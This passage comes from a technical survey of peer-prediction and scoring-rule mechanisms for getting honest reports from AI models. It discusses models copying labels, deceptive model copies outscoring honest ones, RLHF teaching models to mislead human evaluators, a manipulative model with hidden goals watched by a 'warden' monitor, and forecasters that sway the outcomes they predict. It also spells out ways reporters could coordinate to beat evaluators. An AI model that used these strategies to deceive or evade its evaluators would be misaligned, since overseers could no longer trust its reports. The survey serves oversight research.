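For honest reporting to score higher than reporting the clue, the copy has to be right about 82% of the time under TVD information and slightly more than 95% of the time under Shannon information. A 90% copy is therefore accurate enough under TVD information but not under Shannon information, and a 70% copy is not accurate enough under either.

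Signals that take little effort to observe are harder to deal with when they are partly informative, as good grammar is about an essay's quality. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) designed a payment for this case in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. They assume that people who know more also know what people who know less will say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. An expert knows that the answer is Maine, and also that most people will say Florida.

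Each grader can therefore report several things about an essay, such as its length, its writing and its quality. The evaluator pays for each separately, conditioned on what peers report about the cheaper ones. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, graders always agree on length, recognise good or bad writing 90% of the time, and recognise good or bad quality only 70% of the time. Writing and quality match in 80% of the essays. The information a grader shares with a peer, converted to bits, is then as follows:

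| What the evaluator pays for | Grader checks length | Grader checks length and writing | Grader checks length, writing and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's view of length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer's view of writing, beyond length | 0 | 0.320 | 0.326 |
| Peer's view of quality, beyond length and writing | 0 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.34 |

A payment for total information would give the careful grader only about 1% more than a grader who checks length and writing. With separate payments, the evaluator can put more weight on quality, where the careful grader shares 2.8 times as much information as the other. But the amounts of quality information are so small that, in the cheapest solution, the evaluator has to pay about 760 times as much for a bit about quality as for a bit about writing. If the evaluator overestimated the quality information by 0.01 bits, the pay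 would rise by about 3 units, when careful grading is worth 5 units in total.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that graders do best to report everything they have observed, whatever the others do. The proof applies the data processing inequality to all of a grader's signals together, so it requires a complete list of them. If two graders base their quality marks on a hash of the essay's title, their agreement isn't explained by length or writing. They then share a full bit of information at the highest rate of pay, about 60 times what careful graders share.

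### Conditioning on a language model's answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, applied conditioning to crowd workers who copy their labels from a language model. The evaluator doesn't know who copies, but it can also ask a model for labels. It then uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which includes a deduction for matching the peer's answer to a different question, but chooses that question only from those to which the model gave the same label. (With more than two possible labels, two answers "match" if they occur together more often than by chance.) If workers copy exactly the labels the evaluator has, the gains and losses cancel.

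The guarantee against every possible strategy requires two kinds of independence. Once the evaluator's label is known, a worker's copied label must give no further information about the truth. Once the truth is also known, two workers' copied labels must give no information about each other. If both conditions hold approximately, Zhang and colleagues prove that no strategy can beat honesty by more than a bounded margin. But that margin grows quickly. For yes/no questions, a leftover dependence of just 0.01 in each condition allows a gain of 0.28, while honesty in the photograph example earns only 0.60 in their units, which omit the factor of one half.

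They also show that reporters can exploit a leftover correlation between their clues. Call the size of the gap in the clues' joint table d. When d is 0.1, their example has these cases, all for the same evaluator's label:

| Reporter's impression and clue | Peer's impression and clue | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | No, no | 20% |
| Yes, no | Yes, no | 30% |
| Yes, no | Yes, yes | 30% |
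| Yes, yes | No, yes | 10% |
| Yes, yes | Yes, yes | 10% |

Honest reporters disagree on the 10% of questions in the fourth row and earn 0.28. If both say "no" only when their impression and their clue are both "no", they always agree and earn 0.32. For any d up to a quarter, reporters earn 4d(1 − 3d) by being honest and 4d(1 − 2d) by following this rule, so the gain is 4d², or 8d² in Zhang and colleagues' units.

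The example violates their own model's assumption that a worker's impression and clue are independent once the truth is known. In the table, the reporter's impression is never "no" when its clue is "yes". The result still holds, though. If the honest impressions shared no information at all, workers who copied their clues would gain 4d in the same units, which is more than 8d² for every d in this range.

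A weaker condition is enough against "naive" strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest without considering its own view. It requires two honest workers to share more information after conditioning than either two copiers or a copier and an honest worker.

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that crowd workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers labelled with people's preferences. Five language models labelled every item three times, so one set could serve as the evaluator's copy and the others as cheaters' labels.

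The two strong conditions failed. Even when all three sets came from the same model, two of them shared information after conditioning on the third. This makes sense if each set is a noisy reading of the model's underlying opinion. Suppose three readings each match that opinion 90% of the time. Two of them share 0.32 in TVD information, and conditioning on the third reduces this only to 0.115.

The same calculation holds if the three are noisy readings of the truth. Conditioning on an accurate model therefore removes much of what honest workers earn. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may reward the wrong correlations once models are much better than people at the task.

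When the evaluator used the same model as the cheaters, the weaker condition held in every case except GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two sets of GPT-4 labels shared 0.256 in Zhang and colleagues' units after conditioning, while two people's labels shared only 0.225. When the evaluator used a different model, much of the dependence often remained after conditioning on that model's labels.

To test detection, they replaced up to 20% of the labellers with copiers and added two other kinds of cheater, one that answered at random and one that mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how often a genuine labeller would score higher than a cheater, with both chosen at random, when the copiers used GPT-4:

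| Labels | Without conditioning | With conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The only large improvement came in the setting where the weaker condition had failed. The two results are compatible because copiers were a minority in the test. A copier was usually paired with a person, and the two shared little after conditioning. If most workers had used GPT-4, copiers would usually have been paired with each other, and copying could have scored higher than honest reporting.

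Conditioning also wasn't always the best method. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference data, conditioning scored 0.91, while an older statistical method that estimates each labeller's error rates scored 0.96. If an evaluator doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest conditioning on each likely model in turn and keeping the lowest score.

### When most of the reporters deceive

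The theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover only reporters that deceive on their own. Their result for reporters with shared expectations also states that no other equilibrium rewards anyone more than honesty. But reporters in that model have no information beyond their own answers, so the result doesn't cover reporters that share extra information.

They did test what happens when several reporters deceive at once. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions, with one, two or three of them under instructions to deceive. Whether the honest or the deceptive copies scored higher depended on the critic:

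| Deceivers among the four | Higher scores with a 7-billion-parameter critic | Higher scores with a 0.36-billion-parameter critic |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest copies | Honest copies |
| Two | Deceptive copies | Honest copies |
| Three | Deceptive copies | No consistent winner |

With the smaller critic, Qiu and colleagues also compared each copy's score with the score it would have earned by switching its answer while the others kept theirs. On the whole, a copy still scored higher by being honest, even when three of the four were deceptive. In this sense the weak critic could detect deception by a majority, although simply ranking the scores would not have revealed it reliably.

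This fits their argument that someone who knows the right answer can also predict the wrong ones, but it probably wouldn't carry over to reporters that coordinate on a clue. These deceivers followed an instruction to mislead and didn't adjust their answers to raise their scores, so their lies were still about the question. If peers instead base their answers on file numbers, an honest answer doesn't help a critic predict them.

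### Do diverse pools or spot checks help?

A diverse pool helps if its members make different mistakes, but models of similar strength often make the same ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the group's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

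Such a mixture can also restore the incentive to be right. When the reporter that is right 92% of the time is paired with a peer that is right only 66% of the time, about the average for the small judges, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07, the reporter earns 0.152. It would earn 0.160 if it corrected all its mistakes. This incentive is very weak, though, and a reporter that can predict the peer's mistakes could still earn more by repeating them.

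Voting doesn't solve the problem either. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of the questions. This was far more often than the correlations between pairs would suggest, and the excess remained with only one model per company. Comparing the models' answers could not have produced the right answer to the questions they all got wrong.

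Spot checks against trusted answers remove the ambiguity that Gao and colleagues identified, because the evaluator can see whether a report matches the desired signal. They compared two ways to pay for reports that aren't checked, peer prediction and a flat amount. The flat payment needs no more checks than peer prediction, and often fewer.

In the photograph example, suppose a trusted viewer agrees with honest reporters 80% of the time and looking at a photograph costs a reporter 0.03. On a checked photograph, honesty earns 0.30 and following file numbers earns nothing. If the evaluator pays a flat amount for unchecked photographs, checking 10% of them all is enough, because 10% of 0.30 covers the cost of looking. If the evaluator uses peer prediction for unchecked photographs instead, honest reporters earn 0.27 after costs on every photograph, checked or not, while reporters that all follow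 file numbers earn 0.50 on each unchecked one. The evaluator then has to check more than 46% of the photographs for honesty to earn the group more.

If looking takes no effort, as might be the case for a model that processes every image anyway, the flat payment works with any checking rate above zero, while peer prediction still requires 40%. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat payment needs no more checks than any of the schemes they examined. They also report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

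The comparison sets a demanding standard for peer prediction, since honesty has to beat the best coordinated alternative. An evaluator with good reason to believe that reporters don't share extra information could use fewer checks, or none. But for leading language models, the measured correlations give little support for that belief.

An evaluator can also use known answers to judge how far to trust a particular pool of reporters. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring which judges share errors on a small set of trusted examples before counting their votes. However, neither this nor spot-checking works if the people or models supplying the trusted answers share the reporters' misconceptions, because a check then rewards the misconception just as comparison with a peer would.

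## What if the reporter knows or influences its evaluator?

So far, the evaluator has scored reports or acted on them in a fixed way that the reporter could not affect. A reporter that knows the evaluator's standard can gain more from persuasion, but the data processing inequality still holds. The inequality fails if the reporter can change the answer that the evaluator compares its report with, because it can then earn a high score by getting others to copy its report.

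### Knowing how strict the evaluator is

As before, the reporter knows which proposals are safe and wants approvals, and 30% of the proposals are safe. Half of the evaluators now approve a proposal if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the other half only if it is at least 80% likely.

If the reporter knows which kind of evaluator it faces, it can use a different policy for each. As in Bayesian persuasion, it endorses every safe proposal and adds unsafe ones until approval is barely worthwhile for the evaluator. Out of 100 proposals, it can get 30/0.5 = 60 approved by a lenient evaluator but only 30/0.8 = 37.5 by a strict one. On average, it gets 48.75% of proposals approved.

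If the reporter can't tell the two kinds of evaluator apart, it must use one policy for both. Its payoff is then 0 for beliefs below 50%, 0.5 from 50% up to 80%, and 1 at 80% or above. A line from the origin to the first step has a slope of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and one to the second step has a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The steeper line gives the smallest concave function above the graph, so the best payoff at the 30% prior is 0.3 × 1.25, or 37.5%. The reporter gets this by writing for the strict evaluators. Writing for the lenient ones would win approval 60% of the time, but from only half of the evaluators, for a payoff of 30%.

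| | Reporter can't tell | Reporter knows the evaluator is lenient | Reporter knows the evaluator is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 37.5% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Unsafe proposals among those approved | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Information conveyed (bits) | 0.611 | 0.281 | 0.611 |

Only the lenient evaluators do worse when the reporter knows which kind of evaluator it faces. They decide correctly 70% of the time, no more often than without a report, compared with 92.5% when the reporter can't identify them and they receive reports written for stricter readers. They lose this protection if strict evaluators make up less than three eighths of the total, because the reporter then does better to write for the lenient ones.

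The inequality still holds because an evaluator's standard is independent of whether a proposal is safe, so knowing the standard doesn't help the reporter predict a peer's answer. This would change if a developer sent the riskiest proposals to the strictest evaluators, because the evaluator's identity would then be side information about the proposal.

Hiding the standard also lowers the reward needed for full disclosure. If a reporter values each approval at b and knows its evaluator is lenient, the evaluator must offer 0.5b per bit of information about the true state. If the reporter can't tell whether the evaluator is lenient, only the step at 80% matters. Disclosure there requires 0.2b ≤ 0.722w, so a reward w of about 0.28b per bit is enough.

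### Asking the evaluator

A reporter that doesn't know the evaluator's standard might ask for it and adjust the report to the reply. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that this gains the reporter nothing if the evaluator has two possible actions, the payoffs depend linearly on the state, and the evaluator's type, here its standard, is independent of the state. Under these conditions, the reporter can achieve the same results by using one disclosure rule for every evaluator, whatever its standard.

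In the example, if the reporter offered a choice between its two policies, a lenient evaluator would pretend to be strict, because the strict policy lets it decide correctly far more often. So the reporter is limited to 37.5% unless it learns the standard in some other way, such as from the evaluator's past decisions. Kolotilin and colleagues also show that the equivalence fails when the evaluator has more than two actions or when its payoff is not linear in the state. In those cases, a reporter may gain by asking how the evaluator intends to use the answer.

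Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, study an evaluator that has its own evidence. They call persuasion "omniscient" if the reporter knows that evidence. In their example, a regulator wants a depositor to keep money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. The depositor gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank and loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one.

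Under the regulator's best policy, a depositor with no other information leaves an insolvent bank only 10% of the time. An independent source that is right 70% of the time raises this to 43%, and one that is right 82.5% of the time raises it to 67%, even though the regulator knows what the source told the depositor. An evaluator can therefore protect itself with its own evidence, even if it can't keep that evidence secret.

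### When the peer copies the reporter

Suppose a reporter tosses a coin for each photograph and announces the result as its answer. The peer reads the announcement before answering and repeats it 90% of the time. Both say yes half the time, so the mutual information between their answers is one bit minus the entropy of a 10% error rate, or 0.531 bits. For two honest viewers who agree on 80% of the photographs, it is only 0.278 bits. The reporter scores almost twice as much by tossing a coin, although nobody has learned anything about the photographs.

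The proof in the first section requires the chain Q → X → R, from the peer's answer through the reporter's signal to its report. When the peer reads R, R and Q are directly linked, and I(Q;R|X) is 0.531 bits instead of the zero required by the proof.

If the peer copied every report equally often, an honest reporter whose answers were balanced would also earn 0.531 bits. Honesty would not lower its score, but it would have no reason to examine the proposals. When answers are unbalanced, honesty can earn strictly less. For example, if 30% of proposals are safe and the peer copies 90% of the reports, an honest reporter has 0.456 bits of mutual information with the peer, while one that tosses a coin has 0.531.

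The incentive is worse if the peer's behaviour depends on how confident the report sounds. A peer might repeat confident answers 90% of the time but form its own view when the reporter admits doubt. A reporter that looks at the photographs and admits its doubts then scores 0.278 bits, while one that confidently reports coin tosses scores 0.531.

### Collecting reports simultaneously

The evaluator can fix this by collecting all the reports before any reporter sees another's. The peer's answer then stays the same whatever the reporter says, so the original chain holds again and the coin earns zero. The evaluator also has to prevent indirect influence, such as through a shared memory where one model could read another's draft. Methods in which models criticise each other can still use this fix if the evaluator collects and scores independent answers before the discussion starts.

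In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) proves what simultaneous reporting can achieve when agents also care about things other than the score. In Tian's framework, an AI agent privately knows its objective, its capabilities, its beliefs and what it can find out. It reports on these, may then receive more information, and chooses an action that the evaluator may not observe. The report affects the agent's future permissions and rewards, which may give it a reason to lie.

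The evaluator adds a payment like the one that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed for restaurant reviews, which scores the forecast of the peers' reports that an agent's own report implies. Let G be what the agent would gain elsewhere from a particular lie, even if it also chose its best action afterwards. Let D be the expected loss in forecast score from that lie, and w the size of the payment. Because the agents report simultaneously, the lie can't change the peers' reports, and its net gain is

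G − wD.

Lying is unprofitable if w is at least the highest G/D for any possible lie. In the photograph example, an honest "yes" implies an 80% chance that the peer says yes, and a false "no" implies 20%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, D is the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If the lie gained the reporter 3 units (G = 3), w would have to be at least 3/0.72, or about 4.2.

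The theorem also requires that the payment does not depend on the agent's later action, and that introducing the payment changes nothing else about the future. For example, the score must not reveal a peer's report that would otherwise stay secret. Tian shows that a large enough payment exists if there are finitely many kinds of agent, the possible gains from lying are limited, and each kind forecasts its peers' reports differently.

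The evaluator can set the payment only if it knows these forecasts and how much a reporter could gain by lying. The guarantee also covers only one equilibrium, in which the peers are honest. Reporters can still coordinate by basing their reports on file numbers, even when they report simultaneously.

When agents' capabilities vary continuously, no payment of this kind is large enough to make honest reporting optimal. An agent that understates its capability by a small amount h may gain an amount proportional to h, say mh, while its loss under a quadratic score is proportional to h², say wkh². The gain exceeds the loss when h is small enough, and the agent does best to understate by m/(2wk). Doubling the payment only halves this understatement.

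### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An evaluator often can't use this repair for forecasts, because people act on a forecast before its outcome is known. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about what will happen once the forecast is public.

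In their example, a newspaper's AI model predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that they produce exactly the chance they state. Suppose the forecaster is paid by the quadratic scoring rule, earning 1 − 2(1 − p)² if there is a run and 1 − 2p² if there isn't. The results are then as follows:

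| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The forecaster earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it nearly guarantees a run that an honest forecast of 10% would probably have avoided.

The cause is the same mismatch between h and h² as in Tian's result. Misstating an honest forecast by h reduces its accuracy by an amount proportional to h². But it also shifts the true chance of the outcome by an amount proportional to h, and a shift towards certainty makes the outcome easier to predict. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by a fifth of a point, and the only honest forecast is 30%. The forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is then highest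 for a forecast of 23.3%, which makes the true chance 28.7%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases of this kind, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence and there is only one honest forecast. They also show that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best one if the forecast's influence varies smoothly and isn't finely tuned.

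For yes/no outcomes, they show that if the evaluator knows an upper limit on how strongly the forecast can move the outcome, it can choose a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as it likes. But such a rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. In their construction, if the forecast can move the outcome one for one and the permitted error is 0.01 in their units, a small mistake near 67% lowers the score about 130,000 times as much as the same mistake near 50%. They prove that any rule with this guarantee has penalties that grow exponentially in this way. If there are several honest forecasts, the rule still makes the forecaster prefer the highest or the lowest.

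With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the quadratic rule led to an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities.

A different training method avoids the incentive to influence the outcome. The developer holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them, then lets the new forecast change the outcome, and repeats. The model is never rewarded for changing the outcome, so the forecast is honest once the process settles. In the bank example, training moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. What happens to depositors may therefore still depend on the starting forecast.

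Other proposals change the payment or the set-up. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate within a model of yes/no forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters, so they can't all gain from a more predictable world. An evaluator could also keep a random tenth of the forecasts secret until the outcome is known, and score only those. This restores the fixed comparison, but the secret forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them.

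### Did training on approval mislead people?

Human approval is also a comparison that the reporter can influence, because people read the answer before judging it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this influence changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, now long outdated. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

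The training used automatic stand-ins for human ratings, and people then judged the results. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, while 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for the programs. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that people accepted, counted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before → after | False positive rate before → after |
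|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. In the first row, they did worse than chance.

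The results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer most of the questions correctly. The model that supplied the rewards did not see the stories, so it could only favour answers that sounded right.

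Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the rewards no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two rows.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing stories as a realistic picture of people who have no time to check long sources. This describes some oversight fairly, including the cases that motivate peer prediction. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from approval when neither it nor the source of its rewards can access the truth, but it probably exaggerates the effect when they can.

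People's judgements can also shift without any trained persuader. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts, and Wu then secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Using language models as judges did not remove the problem, because nearly all of the fifteen that Wu tested changed their judgements under explicit social pressure. To keep the comparison fixed, an evaluator should therefore record people's own answers before they see the reporter's.

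### Warnings from a second model

When people have to read the reporter's argument, a second model can warn them about it. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people who talked to an AI model before making decisions about whom to hire, which files to share, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In half of the conversations, the model had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. Some participants had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation, but could not block messages.

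The persuader achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the drop was not statistically significant. The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest help, lowering the success rate of models without a hidden goal by 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, for example, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

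Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models replaced the people. Wardens reduced the persuaders' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much less capable than the persuader reduced it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for oversight, where the evaluator's tools may be weaker than the model it evaluates.

In the study with people, the persuader received a personality profile and a summary of the person's relevant knowledge in half of the manipulative conversations. This information did not significantly raise its success in any scenario. The result doesn't contradict the approval example, where knowing the evaluator raised approvals by 11 points. A personality profile gives little information about how much evidence a person requires, and with about 240 manipulative conversations in total, the experiment could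 easily have missed an effect of that size.

The persuaders followed instructions, and nobody had trained them to get past a warden. A developer who rewarded persuasion while a warden was present would encourage the model to learn which tactics the warden misses, adding to what the reporter knows about its evaluator.

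## What if the reporter influences which questions count?

A reporter that can't change its peer's answers may still be able to change which answers the evaluator compares. It can decline questions, choose which ones to answer from a list, or decide how to split a claim into parts for a judge to check. The data processing inequality ranks reports on a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't limit what a reporter can gain by changing the set.

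### Leaving out the hard questions

The viewers in the photograph example agree 80% of the time. Suppose half the photographs are easy and the viewers agree on 95% of them, while the other half are hard and they agree on 65%. Yes and no are equally common in each half. A reporter that honestly answers every question scores 0.30 in TVD information. If it honestly answers only the easy half, and the evaluator averages over the answers it receives, the reporter scores 0.45. But the evaluator then learns nothing about the hard photographs, where it probably needed the most help.

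The inequality holds both for the easy photographs, where the reporter can earn at most 0.45 however it garbles its signal, and for the whole collection, where the limit is 0.30. But these limits apply to different joint distributions, and the inequality doesn't stop the reporter from changing which distribution is used.

The evaluator can fix this by treating "no answer" as a third possible report and averaging over all the questions it assigned. Skipping the hard photographs is then a garbling, and it lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.225. The fix is less reliable under Shannon information. Skipping shares 0.357 bits per assigned question, more than the 0.278 bits from answering every question with a plain yes or no, because the evaluator can infer from a skip that the photograph is hard. An honest reporter can share more than that only if it can state the difficulty along with its answer,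 which shares 0.390 bits.

Counting skipped questions doesn't help if the reporter chooses its own assignment, as when a crowd worker picks 50 photographs from a list of 100. Counting them may also fail if looking takes effort. If the reporter needs at least 0.20 to make looking at a photograph worthwhile, it has no reason to look at a hard one, which earns only 0.15. The evaluator could pay three times as much for hard photographs, but it would have to know which ones they are.

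### Answers that depend on one another

Even if the evaluator fixes the questions, a reporter can base its answer to one question on what it saw in others. Proofs in peer prediction usually exclude this by assuming that the reporter applies the same rule to every question, so the answers are repeated draws from one joint distribution.

The evaluator can justify part of this assumption by giving each reporter the questions in a separate random order. Suppose two reporters say yes to every odd-numbered question and no to every even-numbered one. If they share an order, they always agree and score 0.50 without reading the questions. If their orders are independent, they agree half the time and score zero. The result of Shnayder and colleagues on averaging rules also depends on random ordering, which makes each rule a reporter uses equally likely to be paired with each rule its peer uses.

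The result covers only payments that depend linearly on how often each pair of answers occurs, and only reporting rules that base each answer on that question's own signal alone. Shuffling hides only a question's position, so reporters that can read the file numbers can sort the photographs back into a common order.

The evaluator also has to hide how it will use each question. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment includes a deduction based on some of the questions. If two reporters knew which ones, they could give opposite answers to those and say yes to all the others. They would earn 1 each time, compared with 0.30 for honest viewers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest assigning the questions first and then choosing their roles at random.

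Payments designed for similar questions can reward dishonesty when the questions visibly differ in kind. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, consider a mapping service that asks whether a restaurant is noisy, serves wine or has wheelchair access. In one of their examples, the payment that Shnayder and colleagues designed for similar questions gives two honest reporters an average of −0.08, while a reporter that always gives the same answer earns 0.15 when its peer is honest. This happens because the payment includes a deduction based on comparing answers to different questions, and these questions have different usual answers. Mandal and colleagues correct for this by calculating, separately for each question, how often a pair of answers would occur by chance across the questions used for the deduction. Their proof still assumes that reporters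 apply the same rule to every question, and they point out that this assumption may no longer be harmless when the questions differ.

### Exaggerating a contrast

*Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) was the first paper to design payments for reporters that consider all their signals before answering. Zhang and Schoenebeck argue that this behaviour is natural, since people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter five times in a row and graders compare essays with one another.

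An example with three possible marks shows why this matters. Suppose the marks are equally common, and a peer's mark depends on the grader's own impression as follows:

| Grader's impression | Peer says "low" | Peer says "middle" | Peer says "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose a grader judges one essay middling and another poor. The evaluator picks one of the essays at random, gives the grader a point if their mark for it matches a peer's mark for the same essay, and subtracts a point if it matches the peer's mark for the other essay. If the middling essay is picked, saying "middle" scores 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 on average, while saying "high" scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The grader therefore does better by exaggerating, even though the peer is honest.

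Zhang and Schoenebeck found cases of this kind by computer search. They solve the problem by taking the comparison question from those that only the peer answered. The grader then knows nothing about the other essay, so each mark has a one-in-three chance of matching the peer's mark for that essay. Saying "middle" now earns 0.07 on average and saying "high" loses 0.03. They prove that, with this change, honesty is an equilibrium under a family of payments that includes Dasgupta and Ghosh's, even if reporters may use all their signals.

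The change doesn't always prevent reporters from coordinating. To prevent this, Zhang and Schoenebeck propose a "matching agreement" payment, which depends on whether the peer's answer to the shared question or to the comparison question is more likely to belong with the reporter's answer. The reporter gains a point if it is the answer to the shared question, loses one if it is the other, and gets nothing if they are equally likely. No combination of strategies then pays more than everyone reporting honestly. For yes/no questions on which honest reporters agree more often than they would by chance, this is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment with the new choice of comparison question.

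The proofs assume that reporters can tell the questions apart only by their signals. If reporters can also read file numbers, this assumption fails and they could still coordinate.

### What survives for the determinant payment

Kong's determinant payment multiplies the determinants of two tables of answers, one for each half of the questions. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examined what happens to its guarantees when answers may depend on one another:

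| Guarantee | Meaning | One rule for every question | Answers may depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest equilibrium | Nobody gains by departing alone from universal honesty | Holds | Holds |
| Informed truthfulness | Honesty is also paid strictly more than any combination of reports that ignore the signals | Holds | Fails |
| Dominant truthfulness | Honesty is a best reply whatever the peers do | Holds | Fails |

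The smallest case has four photographs in two pairs. A pair's determinant is zero unless each reporter gives one yes and one no. In that case, it is 1 if their answers match and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the peer is honest. If the reporter received the same signal for both photographs in a pair, it can't tell which one the peer is more likely to say yes to, so its answers don't affect its expected pay. If it received different signals, reporting them honestly gives an expected determinant of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and swapping them gives −0.6. Since the payment multiplies the two determinants, the reporter does best by being honest in both pairs or swapping in both. If both reporters are honest, each earns 0.09 on average.

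Suppose the peer ignores the photographs and always answers yes, no, yes, no. An honest reporter earns nothing on average, while one that gives the same four answers earns 1 every time. Both stronger guarantees fail, because honesty is no longer a best reply to every peer, and two reporters that give these answers without looking earn 1 each. Honest viewers would earn only 0.25, even if their impressions always matched.

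Giving each reporter the photographs in a separate random order would reduce the expected pay from this pattern to zero. But if the reporters could sort the photographs by file number before applying the pattern, they would still earn 2/3 on average, even if the evaluator formed the pairs at random. Newer work has the same problem. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) studies a broad class of payments based on a limited number of questions, but its results also cover only reporters that apply one rule to every question.

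### Letting the reporter help choose what to check

An evaluator that can verify only part of a report may benefit from letting the reporter influence which part it verifies. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) describe a firm that can test a job candidate in mathematics or coding, but not both. The candidate knows both skill levels and wants the firm to believe that the sum of the two is as high as possible.

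If the firm chooses the test in advance, it learns about only one skill. If the candidate chooses, the firm learns the stronger skill and an upper limit on the weaker one. Carroll and Egorov show that the firm can learn both exactly by asking the candidate what share of their total skill is mathematical and giving the mathematics test with probability equal to that share.

For example, a candidate with 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding should report a share of 75%. Whichever test the firm gives, it can work out the other skill from the result and the reported share, and it concludes that the total is 0.8. If the candidate claims a share of 50% instead, the mathematics test makes the total look like 1.2 and the coding test makes it look like 0.4. These are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8. For skills x and y and any claimed share p, the average impression is

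p(x/p) + (1 − p)(y/(1 − p)) = x + y.

The candidate therefore can't gain by lying, and one who dislikes risk does strictly better by telling the truth. The firm doesn't need to know how skills are distributed among candidates.

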